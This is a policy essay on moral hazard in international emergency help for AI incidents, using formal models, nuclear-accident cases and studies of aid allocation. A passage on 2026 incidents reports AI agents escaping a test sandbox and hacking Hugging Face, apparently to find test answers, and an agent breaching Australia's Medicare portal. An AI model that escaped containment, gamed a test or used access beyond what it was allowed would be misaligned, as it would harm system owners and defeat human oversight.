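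The engineered virus is therefore a better case for the critics, though an imperfect one. Foreign doctors and vaccines could greatly reduce the source state's losses, and other countries would find it hard to refuse to send them. But if the virus had already reached those countries, they would need the doctors and vaccines at home, and many people in the source state would have died before any help arrived. A government that counted those deaths would have a large S, and the help would cover little of it.

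Rivalry makes the outcome even less certain. Tran expects the high stakes of a sudden crisis to push states towards urgent cooperation, but also sees strong incentives for them to act alone or exploit the situation. A source state with hostile neighbours cannot count on their self-interest to bring help, because they may prefer to close the border and offer nothing.

### Safety spent on speed

Drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little faster. Economists call this risk compensation, meaning that people use part of a gain in safety to take more risk. If states could recover from AI disasters more easily, they and their companies might build and release powerful systems sooner.

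Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled a similar effect in a 2022 working paper about AI safety research. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model, which Modeling Cooperation and Trager turned into an interactive tool. Each developer chooses from a range of possible systems, and a riskier choice gives a more capable system if no disaster happens. A breakthrough in safety research makes every level of performance safer. A developer could keep its planned performance and run a lower risk, but its rivals have the breakthrough too, and any of them can use it to build something more powerful at the old level of risk. Competition can push developers to trade so much of the added safety for performance that the benefit of the breakthrough disappears.

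A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Let x be how fast a developer or state pushes ahead, and q the chance of disaster that each unit of speed adds. S is again the counted loss, and V measures how valuable speed is. Suppose the developer chooses x to make this as large as possible:

V × ln(x) − q × x × S

The first term is the benefit of speed, which grows more slowly as x rises, and the second is the expected loss. The best speed is x = V/(qS), so the chance of disaster, qx, is V/S, which does not depend on q. If researchers halve the danger of each unit of speed, the developer doubles its speed and the chance of disaster stays the same. The gain cancels exactly because the benefit is logarithmic. Other benefit curves would cancel more than the whole gain or only part of it.

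Promised help, by contrast, leaves q unchanged and reduces the counted loss from S to S − H, so the chance of disaster rises to V/(S − H). With V at $1 billion, S at $50 billion and H at $15 billion, it rises from 2.0% to 2.9%, as in the budget model. Help always raises the chance of disaster here, whereas safety research at worst leaves it unchanged. Help also makes the disaster smaller, and whether the world gains again depends on how H/S compares with R/L. This calculation and the budget model describe alternative ways of using up the protection that help provides, so their 43% rises should not be added together.

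The result about safety research applies only partly to emergency help. A breakthrough that halves the risk halves the developer's own expected loss, and the developer can use all of that reduction to move faster. Containment help that mostly protects other countries does little to reduce the developer's or the source state's loss, so it gives them little reason to speed up. Companies also largely choose the speed, while states receive the promise, and a government could require its companies to keep their old pace. Modeling Cooperation lists a lack of regulation and harm to outsiders among the conditions that make risk compensation worse.

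Research on other kinds of support has mixed results. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a government that makes computing power cheaper for developers. In the model, safety can rise or fall, depending on whether extra computing power improves safety or performance faster. Emergency help doesn't directly improve either, so the study is mainly a reason not to assume that every subsidy makes a race more dangerous.

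Some models suggest that help could have an abrupt effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance under a shared danger of disaster and can keep racing forever only if that danger is low. A developer that weighs only its expected loss would treat a smaller loss from disaster much like a lower chance of one, so help might lead two rivals that had been holding back to start racing. However, the model changes the danger itself, not the firms' losses from a disaster.

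Other work suggests that the prize matters more than the help. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which states trade safety for performance and a disaster would hit all of them. In that model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. This corresponds to a larger V in the simplified calculation, where doubling V doubles the chance of disaster. Help would have to cover half of the counted loss to have the same effect.

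A state's position in the race may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, as long as the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that being behind led human players to make more unsafe choices. Neither study included emergency help, so the effect of a promise on these choices can only be inferred.

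The effect of promised help would also depend on how much of the possible loss a government counts. In the model by Trager and colleagues, developers that care little about safety already build the most capable systems they can afford, and further performance is too expensive to be worth having. A safety improvement then reduces risk, because the developers don't respond by building more capable systems. Promised help likewise would not speed up a government that was already going as fast as it could. A government that counts nearly all of its possible losses has a large S, so the help covers only a small share and barely changes its pace. The promise would do most to speed up governments in between, which count enough of the loss to hold back but not so much that $15 billion in help makes little difference.

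## The case that manipulation and biased allocation matter more

Both arguments so far are based on the assumption that help will arrive. The government has a rough idea of what H will be, and the dispute is about how much less careful that makes it. Other critics worry about how states request and grant help. In an emergency, one government has to claim that it faces a danger, and another has to decide whether to believe the claim, whom to help first and what to ask for in return. Either can exploit this process for its own ends, even if no government has cut its prevention budget.

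### Claims that are hard to check

Anyone can check a claim about a flood against satellite photographs, but the evidence of an AI incident is mostly in the logs of the company whose system caused it and in the victims' networks, which outsiders usually cannot see. Suppose a government reports that an AI agent has broken into its power grid and asks to use a strong AI model to find the grid's weaknesses. The intrusion may be real but small, and by calling it a national emergency, the government could gain access to a model that its own companies cannot build.

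Attackers using AI recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Any of them could already reasonably ask for the best defensive model available. A supplier would struggle to tell an honest victim from a government that mainly wanted the model, which could also be used to find weaknesses to attack.

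A government could also exaggerate to slow down a rival. If its own companies were behind, it might describe a minor accident at a foreign developer as a near-catastrophe and call for a pause to let its companies catch up. The rival would suspect this motive even when a warning was honest. This suspicion may do more harm than the exaggeration itself, because a warning channel is useless if the recipients assume that every warning is a tactic.

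Exaggeration has limits, though, because a government that asks for containment help has to let the helpers in, and experts who find only a minor fault will tell their own government. Money and model access are easier to get on false pretences. A government also has the reasons described earlier, such as blame and lost customers, to hide an incident that began on its own territory, so it is more likely to exaggerate one that began elsewhere.

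### Keeping a hazard open

A state could also leave a real danger in place until others pay to remove it. Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves could steal a dangerous AI model from a badly protected data centre. Securing the data centre would cost $100 million. Each year without protection costs the state $150 million in expected losses and other countries $400 million. The state should do the work at once.

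But suppose the state believes its neighbours will pay it $200 million after a year of haggling. Waiting costs it $150 million in expected losses, but the payment exceeds the cost of the work by $100 million. Its net cost is therefore $50 million, half what it would pay by acting now. Meanwhile, the year's delay exposes the world to $550 million in expected losses.

The trick works only if the neighbours cannot see the state's figures. If they knew the work would pay for itself at home within a year, they could refuse and wait for the state to do it anyway. A threat is much more convincing when removing the hazard really would leave the state worse off, for example because it would have to close a data centre that earns it $300 million a year. The neighbours might then have to pay, but this would be harder to call extortion, since the state would be giving up something valuable for their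 benefit.

### Ukraine and the closure of Chernobyl

Ukraine's negotiations over Chernobyl are a real case of this kind of bargaining. The 1986 explosion destroyed one of the plant's four reactors, and Soviet engineers had restarted the other three by the end of 1987. A fire put reactor 2 out of use in October 1991. Ukraine's parliament then decided to close the whole plant by the end of 1993, but reversed the decision in October 1993. Newly independent Ukraine was short of energy, owed Russia money for gas and relied on Chernobyl for around 5% of its electricity.

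Western governments thought the remaining reactors at Chernobyl were dangerous. At its Naples summit in July 1994, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, called for the plant to close and offered up to $200 million in grants to begin the work. Ukrainian officials put the cost at around $4 billion, including new sources of electricity. In April 1995 President Leonid Kuchma told Western envoys that the plant would close by 2000. On 20 December the G7, the European Commission and Ukraine signed a memorandum of understanding in Ottawa.

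The memorandum presents the closure as Ukraine's own decision, which the G7 and the Commission agreed to support. The programme covered reform of the electricity industry, new energy projects, nuclear safety and help for the plant's workers. Only about $500 million of the roughly $2.3 billion package was grants, and the rest was loans. Lenders were to finance energy projects that met a least-cost test, and the candidates included two half-built reactors at Khmelnytskyi and Rivne.

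Those two reactors became the main subject of dispute. In 1997 an expert panel commissioned by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a bank owned mostly by governments, concluded that finishing them was not the cheapest option. Kuchma warned more than once that Chernobyl might stay open if the West did not pay for replacements. Chernobyl's reactor 1 closed in November 1996, but reactor 3 kept running. In June 2000, during a visit by President Bill Clinton, Kuchma announced that the plant would close on 15 December. The bank approved a $215 million loan for the two new reactors about a week before that date, and Ukraine closed Chernobyl on time. Ukraine later rejected the loan's terms and completed the reactors in 2004, largely without the money.

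The record supports only part of the charge of manipulation. Ukraine did use its neighbours' fear as leverage, and reactor 3 ran for seven years beyond parliament's original deadline. But Ukrainian officials tended to play down the danger rather than exaggerate it, while Western governments stressed it. Closing the plant also meant losing electricity the country needed. Parliament reversed its decision to close it nine months before the Naples offer, which suggests that the energy shortage mattered more at that point than the hope of money. But Western governments had set up a fund for Soviet-built reactors earlier in 1993, so the hope of money may have played some part.

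The G7 was also paying for prevention, since closing a reactor makes an accident less likely. A promise to send help after an accident would have given Ukraine much less to bargain with. For AI, the case is therefore a warning mainly about schemes that would pay governments to shut down unsafe developers or secure their data centres.

### What a helper could gain

Helpers can manipulate too. A government asked to help a rival can delay without refusing, for instance by saying it needs to check whether its defensive model is safe to share. Outsiders could not easily prove that the check was an excuse. Delay is most tempting when the damage stays inside the rival's borders. If an escaped agent is spreading, delay also hurts the helper.

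An assistance mission can also expose the source state's secrets. Besides the access to the model discussed earlier, a foreign team might need network maps and security logs. Its members would learn how the source state protects its most valuable technology, even if nobody had sent them to spy. A source state that expects this may keep the team out. After Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in 2008, the ruling generals delayed visas for foreign relief workers for weeks, and American navy ships waiting offshore with supplies eventually left without delivering them. States offering help in an AI incident could avoid part of this problem by sending tools instead of people, but the tools might contain the helpers' own secrets.

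The few companies and governments that control the best defensive systems have the most power of this kind. They can decide who gets a system, in what order and at what price. They could favour allies by serving them sooner, without refusing anyone.

### Who received help after natural disasters

The evidence on favouritism comes from disaster relief, because no comparable record exists for AI emergencies. Raschky and Schwindt (2009), in *On the Channel and Type of International Disaster Aid*, studied 228 natural disasters between 2000 and 2007. They treated 187 countries as potential donors to each, which gave 42,636 disaster-donor pairs, although missing data reduced the number they could use. They first estimated which donors gave anything, then examined whether those donors gave directly to the affected country or through an international agency, and whether they sent cash or goods.

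Aid depended partly on need. A country was more likely to receive it if the country was poor or if the disaster had killed or affected more people. But countries were also more likely to receive aid if they traded more with the donor or if oil and other fuels made up more of their exports. The estimates imply that raising the fuel share of a country's exports by 50 percentage points had roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of deaths by two to four. That bias is large when two disasters are similar, but it matters much less when one is a flood that kills ten people and the other is an earthquake that kills ten thousand.

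Oil and trade also made donors more likely to give directly. Raschky and Schwindt think donors prefer this because the recipient can see who sent the money. The evidence on cash is weaker, since oil had no clear effect and trade had a clear effect in only some versions of the analysis. The pattern comes mainly from rich OECD countries. Among other donors, many of them oil producers, strategic interests had little clear effect on how they gave.

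*Natural Disasters and Foreign Aid Allocation* (Arezki, Camara and colleagues, 2026) compares how much aid the 20 largest donor governments promised to 189 countries in years with and without a disaster. Promises were about 69% higher in disaster years, but the increase was not largest for the poorest or worst-hit countries. It was about 150% for countries in the second-highest quarter by income, against roughly 65% for the poorest group. Countries whose damage was fairly low relative to the size of their economies saw an increase of about 180%, against roughly 80% for those with the worst damage.

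A smaller percentage increase in aid can still mean more money for a poor country that already receives a lot. The method also replaces zero aid with a value of one before taking logarithms, so the results are hard to convert into dollars. An earlier version of the work, *Foreign Aid and (Big) Shocks* (Arezki, Camara and colleagues, 2025), suggested that political alignment with major donors helps explain which countries with weak governments benefit.

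Donors also don't always pay what they promise. They pledged $9.9 billion after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, but they cancelled a sizeable share and paid only half of the remainder in the first two years. Across all the disasters, Arezki and colleagues found no sign that donors paid out faster than usual. Like the IMF's record, this gives governments a reason not to count on promised help, but it is bad for the victims.

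Speed would matter even more after an AI incident. Fuchs and Siewers (2025), in *The Speed of Aid*, followed the daily decisions of 43 donor countries after 516 sudden disasters between 2000 and 2022. Donors tended to follow one another's commitments, and they reacted faster to commitments from countries with which they competed for export and import markets. The pattern was strongest in aid from one government to another. They conclude that commercial competition can distort relief. The rivalry may still benefit countries that receive help sooner because of it, but countries whose markets nobody is competing for are likely to lose out.

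Other researchers have found less bias. *Foreign Aid in the Aftermath of Large Natural Disasters* (Becerra, Cavallo and Noy, 2014) measured how much aid rose after large disasters between 1970 and 2008. The median increase was 18%, and it typically covered only about 3% of the damage. More severe disasters brought larger increases, richer countries received less, and the study found no evidence that politics or donors' strategic interests affected the amount. These findings conflict less with the others than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. A donor's interests may affect whether it gives, how fast and by what route, while other donors give enough to keep the total roughly in line with need.

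Whether help comes through an international body or from individual governments may matter most for an AI agreement. United Nations aid after floods, storms and droughts went largely where need was greatest, and donor states' interests had little influence, according to *Humanitarian need drives multilateral disaster aid* (2021). So an international body might distribute AI help more fairly than individual governments would. But while the UN can buy food and tents from many suppliers, an AI body would have to obtain the best defensive models from a handful of American and Chinese companies, whose governments could block access.

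Favouritism can also make recipients careless. Raschky and Schwindt cite work by Amegashie, Ouattara and Strobl, who found that international agencies gave less cash and more goods when recipients behaved less responsibly, but individual governments did not. An ally that expects help regardless of its record has less reason to improve it. Meanwhile, citizens of countries out of favour get less help when something goes wrong.

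### The 2026 disputes over access to AI models

Access to advanced AI models already depends on decisions in Washington, as Britain found in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, usually before release and by voluntary agreement with the developers. In June a minister told the House of Lords that it had been one of only a handful of organisations to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

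This changed in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the account to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

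The stated reason was security. A senior American official said the government wanted to review the models and protect American systems before partners received them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That is a reasonable aim if a model can break into networks. But British officials also saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report that ITPro relayed. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive was stronger, and they would have the same difficulty judging a refusal in an emergency.

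The Trump administration soon withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph report cited by Reuters on 12 October in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Few other governments could use a royal summit and a long alliance with the United States to regain access to an AI model.

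Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed". The extent of the interruption is still uncertain. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to models in general. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release.

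On 1 September, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would receive Astra's full cyber capabilities, and the version it sells to the public refuses advanced cyber requests. The restriction has a good safety reason, since the same capabilities would help criminals, but it also means that a company decides which defenders may use its strongest tools.

The institute's later tests suggest how much those defenders might gain. It ran Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, without the usual safeguards, against a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. Both models broke through, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, The Straits Times reported. The network had no human defenders, so the result does not show how the models would perform against a well-guarded target. But a hospital that could use such a model to find its weaknesses would have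 a large advantage over one that could not.

None of these disputes involved an emergency. The institute wanted the models for testing, a form of prevention. Nobody has shown that the White House used access to extract a concession. But the disputes show that a supplier can restrict access at short notice, even for a close ally, and that the ally may have to lobby to get it back.

### When the source state is a superpower

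The main objection is that the aid studies look mostly at poor recipients, while the most likely source states for a catastrophic AI incident are the United States and China, where companies build the most powerful models. Neither would need to exaggerate an incident to get money or depend on a donor choosing it over an oil exporter. After Hurricane Katrina, dozens of governments offered help to the United States, and much of it went unused. If the source state can manage alone, biased allocation has little effect on what happens there.

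The victims may live elsewhere, however. Suppose an agent escapes from an American company and disables hospitals in Kenya. The Kenyan government would need to know how the agent gets in, and it might need a strong model to repair its systems quickly. The United States would be both the source state and the main helper. It would want to limit the harm and the anger against its industry, but full disclosure could expose the company to claims for damages and reveal weaknesses that American officials want to keep secret. The aid studies fit Kenya's position much better than America's.

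Countries with smaller AI developers would be in a similar position. If a company in India or France lost control of a model, its government might depend on American or Chinese tools to contain it. Britain is trying to reduce its dependence. The minister who spoke in the Lords said the government was investing £1.6 billion in domestic AI companies and hardware, but this would not quickly give Britain a rival to Astra.

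Suppliers' self-interest would limit favouritism during a fast-spreading incident, much as it makes threats to refuse help hard to believe. It offers little protection when the damage stays local, for example when attackers use AI to shut down one country's water supply. The victims then depend on how much the supplier values their country, and the studies of disaster relief suggest that oil and trade would affect that.

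## How much of the loss falls on the state where the incident starts

The prospect of its own losses can keep a state careful, but if most of the damage from an AI catastrophe fell on other countries, the state where it started would have little reason to prevent it, with or without a promise of help. Nuclear power is the closest test, because governments have estimated the cost of two large accidents and foreigners helped after both.

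### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, reported in 2005 that official estimates from the 1990s put the cost of the accident at hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades. Belarus estimated its losses at $235 billion over 30 years, and Ukrainian officials estimated theirs at roughly $180 billion by 2015. The authorities moved about 116,000 people away in 1986 and some 220,000 more in later years.

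These estimates are very rough. They include the value of unusable farmland and lost production, and economists had to convert Soviet prices into dollars. Governments seeking aid also had a reason to choose high figures.

Most of the loss from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster fell within the Soviet Union, where the accident started. But the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 and its successor states took on the remaining costs, so the government that had neglected reactor safety paid for only the first few years. Belarus, which had no nuclear power station, spent about 22% of its national budget on the consequences in 1991. By today's borders the accident started in Ukraine, but Belarus accounts for more than half of the two countries' combined estimated losses, and counting Russia's losses would raise the share outside Ukraine further.

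The harm to the rest of Europe was smaller but lasted a long time. British officials restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. The Soviet Union paid other countries no compensation, and those countries have never agreed on a total for their losses.

Moscow refused most foreign help after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, although it accepted an American team that carried out bone-marrow transplants. The largest foreign contribution began in 1997, when the G7 and other donors set up the Chernobyl Shelter Fund to pay for a safer cover over the ruined reactor. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development managed the fund. The work cost about €2.1 billion, including €1.5 billion for a steel arch that engineers slid into place in 2016.

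The Shelter Fund equals about 0.6% of the combined Belarusian and Ukrainian loss, or 1.3% of Ukraine's alone. Adding $10 billion for other foreign help, such as medical aid, which is probably too much, would raise the share of the combined loss to only 3%. If the true loss was a tenth of the official one, the Shelter Fund alone would equal about 6% of it.

Japan bore an even larger share of the loss from the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, when a tsunami disabled a nuclear power station. More than 150,000 people left their homes. In 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation, decontamination, waste storage and dismantling the reactors at ¥23.4 trillion, then about $160 billion. In 2019 the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, had estimated a total of between ¥35 trillion and ¥81 trillion, depending largely on how the authorities dealt with contaminated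 water and the reactors.

The plant's owner, TEPCO, was legally liable for all of the damage but could not pay at once. The government advanced the compensation money, and TEPCO and other power companies are repaying it over decades, partly out of their customers' bills. Japanese households and taxpayers therefore bear nearly all of the cost.

The wind carried most of the airborne radiation from Fukushima out over the Pacific, and foreign losses were small. Some foreign reactions added to Japan's losses. When TEPCO began releasing treated water into the sea in 2023, China, which had bought about ¥87 billion of Japanese seafood the year before, banned it.

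Foreign Red Cross societies and governments gave the Japanese Red Cross about ¥100 billion after the earthquake, including oil from Kuwait worth some ¥40 billion. Nearly all of it went to survivors of the earthquake and tsunami, which had done about ¥16.9 trillion of damage. The gifts equaled about 0.25% of the damage from all three disasters. American forces also lent pumps, a barge of fresh water and aircraft that measured radiation. Nobody seems to have estimated the value of this technical help, which may have been worth more than it cost.

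In both cases, help removed only a small share of the source state's loss, so H/S in the formula was low. But this counts only the help that arrived, and a treaty might have led the two governments to expect more. A reactor also stays in one place, and its fallout usually thins out with distance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adopts the political scientist Louis Pauly's classification, which treats nuclear accidents as fairly simple risks that unfold slowly. Financial crashes and attacks on critical infrastructure are complex and fast, and many AI incidents would resemble them more closely.

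### The AI agent incidents of 2026

Incidents involving AI agents in 2026 show how easily harm can reach another country, though none was close to catastrophic. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models got out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the platform's investigators believe the models expected to find solutions to the test there.

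The investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached only five datasets of customer content, which seemed to relate to such tests. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so the direct harm stayed largely in the state where the incident started. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own system had been responsible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

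Another agent had already caused harm abroad. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It had earlier failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents the government later released to parliament. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

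The Australian government did not detect the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August but told nobody in Canberra until 10 September, when it wrote to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of it after nine days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts". So for almost twelve weeks the Australian government did not know that there had been an incident or which country it came from.

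The damage was slight. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor", and the agent reached only aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

OpenAI faced most of its legal trouble in the United States. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called its leaders' decisions reckless (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). At a Senate hearing that month, Hawley proposed that the rule for developers should be "if you break it, you pay for it." An advocacy group had just sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), seeking an order against further intrusions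 rather than damages.

California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, could cost more. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these were successful attacks and no court has examined the claim. He wants the company to change its practices, give up the profits from them and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the fines would be at most $400,000. But a court could count violations differently, and the profits could be worth far more. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

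Australia has mostly responded with new rules. It plans an AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies, and it is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in evidence that Australian law had let developers decide whether to report such a breach, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported. Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI was not expected to face consequences for the breach, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal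 penalties* on the aggregator HeadTopics.

The United States, as the source state, paid very little. Australia directed its anger at the company, and American companies will have to follow new Australian rules. British Columbia also targeted the company, suing OpenAI over a mass shooting whose perpetrator had used ChatGPT, according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Claims like these can make a developer more careful, but they add to S only if the home government worries about its companies' losses.

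A catastrophe would put far more pressure on Washington than the breach of a statistics portal did. How much of the damage would fall on the United States, or on any other state where an incident starts, depends on what kind it is.

### An engineered pathogen

If somebody used an AI system to design and release a dangerous virus, travellers could carry it from the place of release to the rest of the world within weeks. COVID-19 shows how much harm a virus can do far from where it starts. The World Health Organization estimated about 14.9 million more deaths than normal worldwide in 2020 and 2021, almost none of them in China, where doctors found the first known cases. China was also harmed, by years of restrictions and by a large wave of deaths after it lifted them in December 2022.

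The source state could be hard to identify. The attacker might use a model from one country, order genetic material from another and release the virus in a third. In June 2025, more than five years after the first cases of COVID-19, a WHO advisory group still could not say how the pandemic had begun. A government that expects such doubt has less reason to fear blame, which lowers the loss it takes into account. Its own deaths and economic damage would still make S very large.

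Once the virus had spread, H would probably be small, because other countries would need their doctors and vaccines at home. A foreign team that stopped the outbreak early would spare the source state much of its loss, but it would spare the rest of the world far more.

### A self-spreading cyberattack

Malicious software spreads wherever computers share a weakness. In June 2017, attackers whom the United States and Britain identified as Russian military hackers planted a program called NotPetya in Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Some Russian companies suffered too, but most of the loss fell outside Russia, which denied responsibility.

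An incident may not have a single source state. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, used a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, and the US government later attributed the attack to North Korea. AI supply chains raise similar questions. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the hypothetical example of a company in South-East Asia whose medical chatbot, built on an American model, gives wrong advice. The company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

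If an escaped agent attacked computers regardless of borders, a source state's share of the damage would roughly match its share of the world's vulnerable networks, which would be large for the United States and tiny for Estonia. A small state's S could be so low that even modest help might remove half of it. But much containment help would benefit other countries. A British security researcher stopped most of WannaCry's spread by spending about $11 to register an internet address that the program checked before it attacked.

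### A failure of domestic infrastructure

The source state comes closest to bearing the whole loss when an AI system that runs its power grid, hospitals or payments fails. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain lost electricity within seconds, for reasons unrelated to AI, and Portugal also lost power because the two grids are connected. Power from France and Morocco helped Spanish engineers restart the system. The failure had clearly started in Spain, and most of the people affected lived there.

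In such a case, if neighbours' power lines or engineers halved the length of a blackout, H/S might approach one half. Help still could not undo the deaths in the first hours, and voters would know which government to blame. Help would also come from neighbours whose own systems might be at risk, as Portugal's were.

The loss spreads further if many countries depend on the same provider. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of airlines and hospitals on several continents. A similar failure at an American AI provider would begin in the United States but could shut down payments in Poland. Wilkinson and colleagues also expect AI crises to cascade, for example when a cyberattack causes panic in financial markets, so even a local failure may spread.

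### Loss of control over a capable system

An AI system that escaped its developer and copied itself would need powerful chips, and most AI supercomputers are in the United States, with China second. Many copies of an American or Chinese system would therefore probably run in its home country, where the authorities could seize the machines. Part of the harm would then fall there too. But an escaped system running in a single data centre can attack targets in any country, as the Medicare breach showed on a tiny scale.

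Identifying the source state should be easier than with a virus, because few companies can train such a system and each would recognise its own model. But the developer may keep quiet or not notice the escape for weeks.

In the extreme case, nobody can contain the system, or the catastrophe is so wide that no country has anyone to spare. H is then zero, so a promise of help gives the source state no reason to be less careful. Even a small chance of this outcome can matter a great deal in the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary loss of control would cost the source state $100 billion and that help would halve this. If ministers considered nothing else, the promise would double the yearly chance of an incident. But suppose they also see a 1% chance that the incident will run out of control and cost $30,000 billion, whether or not help comes. The expected loss they take into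 account rises to about $399 billion, of which help removes about $50 billion, so the promise raises the chance of an incident by only 14%.

That protection disappears if help could prevent the worst outcome. If foreign teams could also cut the 1% chance of that outcome to 0.5%, they would remove half of the counted loss, and the chance of an incident would double again. Ministers who dismiss the extreme case as science fiction will leave it out of S.

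### Where the source state suffers most

Spillover to other countries weakens prevention even if nobody promises help. In the model without help, a government that counts only its own loss settles at a yearly incident chance of k/S, while one that counts every country's loss equally settles at k/L. An incident is therefore L/S times as likely under the first government. The table compares this increase with the effect of a promise.

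| Kind of incident (invented figures, in billions of dollars) | Worldwide loss (L) | Source state's loss (S) | Promised help (H) | Chance of an incident because foreign losses go uncounted (L/S) | Further rise caused by the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of domestic infrastructure | 100 | 90 | 5 | 1.1 times | 6% |
| Loss of control that states can contain | 1,000 | 500 | 15 | 2 times | 3% |
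| Loss of control that nobody can contain | 100,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 4 times | 0% |
| Spreading cyberattack from a large economy | 100 | 25 | 2 | 4 times | 9% |
| Engineered pathogen | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 times | 1% |
| Spreading cyberattack from a small economy | 100 | 2 | 1 | 50 times | 100% |

The state where an incident starts bears most of the loss only in domestic failures and, less certainly, in a loss of control that stays close to home. In a pandemic, most of the loss falls elsewhere, but a promise of help would add little carelessness because little help would be available. The fifty-fold figure for a small economy overstates the effect, since the probability of an incident cannot rise above p₀.

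The view that moral hazard is not a serious worry is therefore hardest to defend when a spreading cyberattack starts in a small state. Even then, the promise could be worth making. If the same help stopped 80% of the worldwide damage from each incident, the expected worldwide loss would fall by 60% even if the promise doubled the number of incidents.

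## What past disasters, bailouts and nuclear accidents show about prevention

The formulas describe how a government would respond to promised help if it weighed every dollar. Real governments may respond much less or much more. The closest evidence comes from governments, most of them poor, that could expect help after a natural disaster, a financial crisis or a nuclear accident.

### Why relief might end prevention altogether

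Studies of disaster relief start from the Samaritan's dilemma, which the economist James Buchanan presented as a game in 1975. *Aid, Natural Disasters and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Raschky and Schwindt, 2009) applies it to a donor country and a country at risk. In each cell below, the first number is how well the donor does and the second is how well the recipient does.

| | Recipient takes precautions | Recipient neglects them |
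|---|---|---|
| Donor does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Donor helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |

The donor does better by helping, whatever the recipient has done. The recipient knows this, so it neglects its precautions and gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3. In another version of the game, the donor prefers to help only a careless recipient. The outcome is the same, because a government decides on flood defences years before the flood. By the time the donor chooses, the defences are missing and the donor would do worse by refusing.

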